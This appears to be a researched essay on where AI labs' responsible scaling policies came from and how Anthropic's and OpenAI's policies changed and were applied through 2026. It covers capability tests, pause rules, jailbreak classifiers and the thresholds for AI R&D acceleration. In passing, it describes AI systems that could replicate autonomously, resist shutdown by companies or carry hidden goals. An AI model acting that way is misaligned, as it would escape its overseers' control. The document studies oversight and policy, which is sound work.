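Christiano was working at OpenAI when he published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began as a project. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, dated 31 July 2023, he wrote that he had been excited about incubating the project and had encouraged it to work on tests for dangerous capabilities.

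ARC Evals had asked him to write the post because some people in AI safety thought publishing test results was harmful. They worried that investors would see from the results how capable AI had become, and that this would speed up progress. The results were mostly about language model agents, programs that let a language model take a series of actions towards a goal.

Christiano's reply is about takeoff. He argued that if companies spend billions on making language models larger but only millions on agents, a small extra investment in agents could make AI much more powerful. The longer people neglect agents, the more abrupt the eventual improvement. Investing in agents now would use up some of this neglected potential, which he called an "overhang", so progress would be slower later.

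He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day today, about half a day would be regained later, although he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth twice as much once AI is very powerful. On these numbers, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now. He thought later time was worth even more for government policy, which makes speeding up slightly better overall. But he was ambivalent about improving agents and strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to make AI safer.

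In a footnote he applied the same reasoning to a whole takeoff. He imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk, because further scaling would have been prohibitively expensive and an intelligence explosion might have been several times slower, since AI would already have been using much more of the world's hardware.

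He had defended this view against Yudkowsky in 2021, when he explained the jump in computer Go by how little people had previously spent on it. He now used it to defend ARC Evals' work. He thought that most of the risk over the next few years came from the possibility that humanity would be taken by surprise, and that better public understanding of AI's abilities could cut the risk by tens of per cent. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing such information at five to ten times the harm from the acceleration.

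Christiano's July post connects takeoff to testing two months before the first scaling policy. But to support the claim that these policies originated in arguments for gradual progress, he would have had to argue that progress will be gradual, so tests will give a warning in time. He argued instead that progress may be abrupt wherever investment lags, and that measuring and publishing what AI can do makes surprises less likely. He didn't propose that developers pause when a test reaches a particular result.

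He also thought the case for measurement was strong whichever side of the takeoff debate was right. He pointed out that developers who wildly underestimate their models are central to Yudkowsky's stories about how AI goes wrong, although he expected Yudkowsky to oppose publishing the results.

### Karnofsky and Barnes

Karnofsky is an institutional link between the forecasting work and the policies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which published Cotra's and Davidson's reports. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), published some months before the first scaling policy, he sketched a voluntary standard with most of the elements of an RSP. If an AI seemed capable of everything needed to replicate autonomously, its developer could not deploy it or scale up significantly without strong assurances of security and alignment. Reputable outsiders would test the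 security by trying to break into the developer's systems, and the developer would have to explain publicly why it believed the AI was aligned.

His threshold for replication was quite high. An AI would meet it if, starting from its own weights, it could probably multiply into thousands of copies that controlled tens of millions of dollars, and could withstand a few private companies trying to shut it down.

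He expected any early standard to be "squishy", since developers could choose a lenient auditor or abandon the standard. He thought it would still help by making it harder and more embarrassing to release models that nobody could show were safe. Once several leading companies had signed up, it would look odd for others not to. He based this on farm animal welfare, where he had seen a similar cascade. So one source for the idea of a voluntary corporate pledge that spreads by example and later becomes law was outside AI.

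The essay also discusses Davidson's takeoff model in a different section, where Karnofsky considered the objection that AI could quickly become much more powerful than its supervisors and so harder to align. He wrote that he wanted to give Davidson's analysis more attention, and that it implied there could be "mere months" between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. He expected a takeoff that would be explosive by historical standards, but he hadn't seen a reason to give the objection's scenario a probability above 50%.

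His section on standards doesn't mention any of this. He had read the forecast and proposed a test-and-pause rule in the same essay, but he didn't use the forecast to justify the rule. A gap of only months would also be an awkward premise for such a rule, because a developer would have very little time to build the protections it needed.

Karnofsky wrote that he claimed no credit for new ideas and had drawn heavily on conversations with Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on risks from advanced AI. If so, Christiano was probably a source for this early sketch as well as for the documents that followed.

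Karnofsky disclosed in the essay that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he said this might affect his views. Through this connection, an idea discussed at Open Philanthropy could easily have reached Anthropic without anyone citing a report. Cotra's forecasting report had also come out of discussions with Christiano and Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive. These connections make influence plausible, but nobody has published evidence of a particular conversation in which a takeoff forecast led to a rule in the policy.

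Beth Barnes led ARC Evals when it published its post. Her name appears there only in a footnote, which links to her and Christiano's views on regulation and pauses and notes that opinion within the group varied. The acknowledgements don't name her, presumably because she led the group giving the thanks. She didn't write any of the main works on takeoff, and the post doesn't show whether she relied on them.

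The people who worked on Anthropic's policy didn't all come from the gradualist side either. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft it, had spent three years at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, though he could still have come to expect gradual progress.

### The citation check

The ARC Evals post has five footnotes. One lists earlier discussions of responsible scaling, including a press release from a California state senator, a speech by the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic's announcement. Another cites two 2023 works on AI and biological weapons. The other three define "scaling", explain an edit to the post and list ways that countries could enforce rules on each other. None cites Christiano's essay, AI Impacts, Cotra or Davidson. The post also warns, without citing a source, that AI able to automate AI research could cause a "quick acceleration".

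Anthropic's 22-page policy links to about two dozen destinations, none of which is a work on takeoff. Roughly half are Anthropic's own papers, policies and web pages, and four belong to the Alignment Research Center or ARC Evals. The rest include the White House's announcement of voluntary commitments, an encyclopedia article on biosafety levels, a government handbook on secure facilities, and pages about the people writing a report on how to protect model weights.

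The page that sets out the testing schedule does link to two papers that concern forecasting of a kind. One is the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and several colleagues, and the other is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers. Both are about how language models change as they grow, not how fast AI will transform the world.

The missing citations are only weak evidence against influence. Company policies aren't expected to cite sources the way academic papers are, and ARC Evals wanted to win over readers who thought it was too early to worry, so citing a theory of AI takeoff might have put them off. But ARC Evals did cite sources for the contested claim that language models could help people make bioweapons. It cited none for the claim that warning signs would come early, so it probably didn't expect readers to dispute it.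 Anyone who says the policies came from takeoff forecasting has to argue from the people involved and the policies' design, because the connection doesn't appear in the documents.

### Biosafety levels

Anthropic said it modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels. The analogy explains why each level is a set of precautions that adds to the one below, and why more dangerous models need higher levels. It also explains why Anthropic separated the danger of possessing a model from the danger of using it, since a laboratory can spread a disease by accident.

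The biosafety model doesn't explain the promise to test during training. A laboratory can look up the right biosafety level for a known virus before the virus arrives. Anthropic itself noted that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels cover AI that nobody had built. It had to add rules that biosafety doesn't need, such as a safety buffer, a schedule of tests and a promise to define each new level in time, and these rules depend on gradual progress.

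### Government proposals and the White House commitments

Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic said that its ASL-2 deployment measures overlapped substantially with these commitments and that its ASL-2 security measures went beyond them. According to ARC Evals, several companies had also committed to test their models for "self-replication", another name for the ability that ARC Evals studied.

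The commitments therefore explain much of what Anthropic promised to do for the models it already had. They don't explain ASL-3, or the promise to stop training if protections aren't ready. A promise to test for self-replication doesn't specify what the developer should do if the model can self-replicate.

Anthropic didn't name any of the other government proposals, so it is harder to tell what it took from them. The idea of responsible scaling may also have influenced policymakers, since the British minister and the California senator in ARC Evals' footnote were already talking about it. ARC Evals wrote that it had designed RSPs as a first step for companies to take themselves, not for policymakers.

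Anthropic based the detailed ASL-3 security measures on a forthcoming report on protecting model weights by Sella Nevo of RAND, a policy research organisation, with Dan Lahav and others. The report was not the source for when Anthropic would need those measures.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

People were testing models for dangerous capabilities before anyone published a scaling policy. On 1 August 2023, ARC Evals released an account of its work on GPT-4 and Claude, and Anthropic's policy links to it. According to Christiano, the account left out transcripts and details of the agents, and he hoped ARC Evals would eventually share much more.

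*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 with Toby Shevlane as lead author, made the general case for testing. It argued that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities because the methods that produce useful AI tend to produce harmful abilities too, such as offensive cyber skills and strong manipulation skills. Most of its named contributors worked at Google DeepMind or at universities, but they also included Christiano and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. People from both sides of the later collaboration had therefore endorsed the case for testing four months before the policies appeared.

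This work explains why the policies use capability tests and why autonomous replication is so prominent in them. It also gives Anthropic a reason, independent of any theory, to expect early signs of dangerous skills. The company had already seen a weak form of one such skill in Claude 2, and it cited that result rather than a forecast when it promised regular tests.

A weak skill in one model doesn't show how strong that skill will be in the next, though. To choose a buffer, Anthropic needed some view of how large that step would be, which testing practice alone doesn't provide.

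### A regulation paper with similar rules

The strongest alternative to takeoff forecasting as a source for Anthropic's testing schedule is a paper on government regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Its authors worked at GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and various universities and policy institutes. None listed an affiliation with Anthropic or ARC Evals, but they thanked Karnofsky and Clark for feedback or input. Several of the paper's proposals resemble Anthropic's rules.

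| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Limit the jump to a multiple of the computation used for the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms | Test after every 4x increase in effective compute |
| Repeat a light risk assessment of deployed models regularly, for example every three months | Test every three months |
| Predict a model's capabilities before training it, partly from small-scale experiments | Forecast a model's capabilities before every training run |
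| Add more checkpoints for tests, or make training conditional on safety and security milestones | Test during training, and pause if containment measures aren't ready |
| Secure a model that poses severe risks, and consider deleting it | Lock down a model that has passed the next level, and decide whether to delete it |

The paper also sorted models into four risk categories, with different rules for deploying each. Its examples range from a chatbot that can answer primary school questions about biology to an assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture. An assistant in between can help make vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them. This grading resembles Anthropic's but doesn't use the biosafety names.

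The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic copied anything. Three months is a natural interval for a company, and by the middle of 2023 many people were discussing such ideas. The paper cites a GovAI survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. With that much agreement, a company could have arrived at a rule of testing and pausing without drawing on any particular essay.

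The paper is especially relevant because its first concern, the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", is the opposite of the one a gradualist account would suggest. A model's overall performance, measured by how well it predicts text, has tended to improve smoothly with more computation and data, but particular skills can still appear quite suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

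Other researchers had argued that this suddenness is a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing tests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step improves steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success on the whole problem jumps from about 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters, since people care whether a driverless car crashes or a calculation is correct. They added that a developer may not know in advance which smoother measure would predict the result. Measuring each step is a good idea if a developer knows the steps, but otherwise it might discover the right measure only after the skill has appeared.

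People can argue for testing because they expect a warning, or because they can't predict what a model will do. Anderljung and colleagues gave the second reason, and the 286 references in their paper include none of the main works on takeoff. They did cite other writing by the forecasters, including Christiano on detecting anomalies in models and Cotra on training AI to help with alignment.

Their rule against large jumps is an attempt to make progress gradual, whereas the forecasters try to predict whether it will be. Christiano's October proposal to limit the growth of effective compute, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, has the same aim. Such a limit is useful even to someone who thinks AI would otherwise advance in leaps. But it controls only the size of the training run, so a skill that appears abruptly within one small step would still come as a surprise.

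The paper doesn't explain all of Anthropic's design. It doesn't choose a multiplier, and it says that a large jump would need a more precise definition. It also proposes nothing like Anthropic's 6x safety buffer. If Anthropic started from these proposals, it still had to decide how far ahead of the danger a test should trigger.

### Anthropic's research on scaling

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, described the same combination of smooth overall improvement and sudden gains in particular skills more than a year before Anthropic's policy. Its findings explain why Anthropic used a model's loss, which is predictable, to measure effective compute but tested separately for dangerous skills. Amodei drew the same distinction at the November 2023 summit.

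This source best fits Anthropic's stated reasons, and the company linked to it from the policy. It is an uneasy basis for a buffer, however, because a model with a sixth of the effective compute may show no sign of a surprising skill. Anthropic seems to have relied on a predictable measure and hoped that the dangerous skills wouldn't be too surprising. That hope is close to Christiano's belief that a weaker version usually comes first. Anthropic may have gotten it from him, from the tests of Claude 2, or from common sense.

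### The search for a compromise

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither ARC Evals nor Anthropic mentioned the letter in its document, but the letter had publicized roughly the same disagreement over a moratorium that ARC Evals hoped to bridge.

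At least two of the three people ARC Evals thanked by name thought a good pause would be safer than a scaling policy. Christiano wrote in October that a durable, global and well-enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce risk further. He considered it politically difficult and costly, and didn't want it to be the only option. He had mostly recommended voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action. Karnofsky would also have chosen a global pause if everyone had shared his views. He supported RSPs because he thought people who disagreed with him about the danger could still agree on conditions for stopping.

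Karnofsky imagined that a global pause might eventually give way to a series of small increases in scale, each followed by another pause, possibly for decades. This is a stricter version of the testing that Anthropic promised. It is meant to keep each step small enough to be safe, and it doesn't depend on whether AI would advance in small steps if developers were left alone.

The search for a compromise explains the policies' conditional form better than any forecast does. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous now cannot agree on a fixed six-month pause, but they can agree on a conditional one if they agree on what evidence would show that AI is dangerous.

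The search for a compromise doesn't explain why anyone should expect that evidence to arrive before a catastrophe. Unlike someone who wants a six-month pause, someone who wants to tie a pause to test results instead of a date needs an opinion about whether it will.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a GovAI paper dated 30 September, proposed a similar conditional scheme for the whole industry. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. They analyse the capabilities, put precautions in place and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper came out four days after ARC Evals' post, but Jide Alaga had worked on it during GovAI's 2023 winter fellowship, so at least some of the work was probably older than the post. GovAI had also hosted Davidson's talk on takeoff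 that March, so even this parallel proposal came from an organisation where people had heard the forecasts.

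## What happened when the policy was used

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. In 2023, the designers could only guess whether dangerous skills would grow slowly enough for regular tests to catch them. The revisions and the test results around them give some evidence on this question. The evidence is observational because nobody applied the policy to some models and withheld it from others. The developers also mostly chose what to measure and publish.

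### The interval, the buffer and the next level

Version 1.0 depended on gradual progress mainly through its testing interval, its 6x safety buffer and its promise to define each danger level before Anthropic trained a model at the level below. By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped all three.

| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | Safety buffer | Rule for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
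| 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x | Write its tests before training a model at the current level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Every 4x, or after six months of improvements to a finished model | No fixed size | Still in force |
| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0 | No fixed size | Dropped two months earlier, in 2.1 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports replace the testing interval | None | None |
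| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis of significantly more capable models | None | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog that gives reasons for most of this. Version 3.4 was still the latest version on the company's policy page in mid-November 2026.

When Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval in version 2.0, it also replaced the 6x buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. It still considered a precise buffer an "aspirational goal", but thought the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. A 4x interval is safe only if the buffer is larger than 4x, so without a precise buffer Anthropic could no longer say that its interval was safe.

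From October 2024, version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each dangerous capability. Under the 2023 policy, a model could continue if it stayed below fixed triggers in the company's tests. Anthropic explained that tests written in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It said in its announcement that it was drawing on risk management in other high-consequence industries, which is roughly what Campos had asked for a year earlier.

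Anthropic substantially weakened the autonomy test at the same time. A model that could replicate and adapt at the level Anthropic had first considered would now prompt more tests and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said it had originally chosen this trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities did not call for ASL-3. This fits Christiano's view that autonomous replication would come before almost anything catastrophic, but Anthropic treated the gap between replication and catastrophe as wide enough that stronger protections could wait.

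The next-level rule lasted until March 2025. Anthropic dropped it because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. This problem with levels can arise even if every skill improves smoothly. A model may be close to the danger threshold in biology and far from the one in AI research, so it doesn't pass from one level to the next at a single moment.

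Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also replaced this commitment with two kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals for protections, and Risk Reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify continuing. Anthropic now separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone, because if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world might end up less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

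Anthropic still promises to pause, but under narrower conditions. If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors at that level have shown strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it may consider pausing in other cases.

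Anthropic, the first company to adopt a scaling policy, also wrote in the 2026 versions of its policy that AI was developing too rapidly for it to specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations would settle whether a model had passed a threshold. Less than three years earlier, ARC Evals' first question to developers had been which specific observations would show that it was unsafe to continue.

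Anthropic attributed these changes to the burden of frequent testing, immature measurement, rigid categories and competition, and did not report that a model had jumped past a threshold between two tests. The record therefore gives no direct support to the prediction that the policy would fail through a sudden jump, though it does support doubts that anyone could specify what would count as a warning. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. One success it listed was that the policy had worked as a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline made the company finish safety work it might otherwise have put off.

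### ASL-3 protections without a clear result

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it turned on its ASL-3 protections for the first time, because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons. In one trial described in the model's system card (the safety document Anthropic publishes with a release), people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using the model. The plans written with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about two and a half times the internet-only group's 25%. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, raised scores to about 1.7 times the internet-only average, and Anthropic released it the same day under the weaker ASL-2 protections.

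Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 without having determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold. It said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Under the fixed triggers of 2023, an ambiguous result might have allowed Anthropic to release the model with the old protections. The 2024 rule required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough from the threshold, and it couldn't. Anthropic also argued that deciding a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that turning the protections on early would let it improve them through use. It ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections.

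Anyone who expected gradual progress should have predicted an unclear result. If a skill improves smoothly, several successive models will score near any given threshold, and the test's error will be larger than the differences between them. A sudden jump would have given a clearer result, since one model would have failed the trial completely and the next would have passed it easily. Smooth progress therefore makes decisions harder near the threshold, where the policy requires them.

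The protections included classifiers (separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users who need them, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. They were ready when the model was, so Anthropic didn't have to pause. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security half of ASL-3 to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee determined to steal the model. The company reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

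In biology, then, a weaker form of the skill appeared first, the tests detected it, and the protections were ready in time for the release. But the trial measured written plans, not weapons, and because the model was released with protections, nobody found out how dangerous it would have been without them. It is therefore unknown whether Anthropic acted long before the real threshold, just before it or slightly after it.

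### A smooth index and abrupt skills

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks the best model at each date. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Between GPT-5 and Astra it grew at about 16 points a year, so on this index the faster rate continued without a sudden jump.

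Scores on individual tests have followed a very different pattern. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September under the same standard conditions.

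Averaging is one reason an index can rise smoothly while the individual skills it measures appear suddenly, as in Davidson's picture of a rising flood. If an index is the average of 100 all-or-nothing skills, and each new model gains five of them, the index rises by five points each time. Someone watching the index could predict that the next model will gain five skills, but not which five.

The scoring scale can also make steady improvement look like a jump. On ARC-AGI-3, scores of 0.5%, 30.2% and 62.7% mean the odds of getting a given point are about 1 to 199, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. The odds improved about 86-fold in the four months or so to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks. Both rates are a little over or under threefold a month.

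This should only partly comfort a developer. The line has three points, from two companies. Only one was available in March, and its score was so close to zero that small errors matter a great deal. The Foundation changed its figure for the best model in March from 0.37% to 0.5% when it revised its paper. A developer would also have needed to know in advance that odds were the right scale, a problem Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out about smoother measures in general.

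Tools also affect how well a model performs. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory) that used features OpenAI had designed. Anthropic's 2023 rule of testing every three months was partly meant to catch improvements like this, which need no new training run.

Cyberattack skills have advanced faster than the general trend. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models had substantially exceeded the trends it had been following. The overall index stayed on trend during the same year. This doesn't show a jump in AI Impacts' sense, but a much smaller surprise can defeat a testing policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges among the limitations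 of its case on misaligned AI that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's policy has two danger levels, High and Critical, for several kinds of risk. In cybersecurity, a High model could remove obstacles to attacking at scale, and a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it said that Astra was Critical. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

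The lower level came first, as the gradual premise requires, and the higher one followed a little under seven months later. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would have grown about 3.5-fold in that period, enough for one or two rounds of tests at the 2x interval OpenAI adopted in 2023. At 81x a year, it would have grown about twelvefold, enough for three or four rounds.

The seven-month figure is rough because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. If the model fell slightly short of that level, the real gap was shorter. OpenAI's levels also differ from Anthropic's, so the figure can't be transferred directly. But Anthropic expected in 2023 that security for its fourth level would take years to plan, and the only published interval between two adjacent danger levels at a leading company is much shorter. There was a warning in this case, but a developer that waited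 for it before starting to build the next level of protection would have had about half a year.

### A test for doubled progress

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models' ability to do AI research. It feared that models able to advance AI development could cause rapid and unpredictable progress that outpaced its testing. This concern differs from the worry about a sudden jump in one skill, since progress can be smooth and still too fast to keep up with. Five months later, Anthropic split the threshold in two, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

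In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if the rate of progress doubles, meaning two years' worth of progress happens in one year. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows 9x a year, so a doubled rate means growth of about 81x, not 18x. The 9x is an illustration, not a measurement of Anthropic's actual pace.

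A doubled rate is not enough by itself. All of the following have to be true:

- Anthropic observes or expects the doubling, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
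- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The second comparison in the first condition was new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without AI's help. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9x a year to 3x without AI, but AI's help kept it at 9x. Since 9 is 3 squared, progress would be twice as fast as expected without AI, and the April version would count this as a doubling. The July version doesn't, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace gave no strong reason to expect a runaway one. The July version also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", while the April version required only that it could happen. Anthropic admitted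 that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The company warned, in line with Davidson's model, that doubling its researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

When the threshold is met, Anthropic promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, examine its models systematically for signs of hidden goals, and improve its own search for jailbreaks until it beats the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It will also keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from staff or AI systems. At least one outside expert must review its published findings. Anthropic promises to stop only in the cases that depend on its competitors.

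### Whether Anthropic has met it

METR, the group that introduced RSPs in 2023, has become one of the main outside judges of whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 report, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

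Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

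METR published a broader study the same day, after spending about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

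If the old pace was the 9x a year in Anthropic's example, and the index rises in step with the number of doublings of effective compute, then a rate 1.9 times as fast is 65x a year, with a confidence interval from 27x to about 470x. Under the 4x testing interval that Anthropic abandoned in February, tests would have been due every four months instead of every seven and a half. At the ends of the range, they would have been due every five months or every two and a half. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so a company that publishes a Risk Report every three to six months may finish training more than one model between reports.

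Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, but progress had less than doubled. Although such self-reports are unreliable, the gap illustrates Anthropic's warning about productivity well.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't easily check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*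 (2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

Whether progress looks gradual also depends on which models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the rate of progress never changed, apart from a single step up at Claude Mythos. When the unreleased models are included, that step becomes part of a steepening curve. Developers see the models in between, so a change that looks like a jump to the public can look continuous to them. An RSP depends on progress being gradual mainly for the developer, but the outsiders who are supposed to hold the developer to its promises see fewer of the steps.

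Several people who had thought hard about takeoff were surprised by the result or disagreed about what it meant. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

Anthropic's own position changed within about two weeks, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the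 threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The last two statements are compatible, because the rule covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Zinner explains that this wording matters because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would be deciding about work it had already done. A determination based on expectation has a different weakness, because it depends on forecasts. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian account of the filings, stresses that there is no evidence of a system that can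 improve itself without people.

Anthropic relied on a forecast when it first declared that a threshold for accelerating AI research had been met. In 2023, it had planned to forecast each model's abilities before training but to act on test results. As of 12 November 2026, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, and McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.
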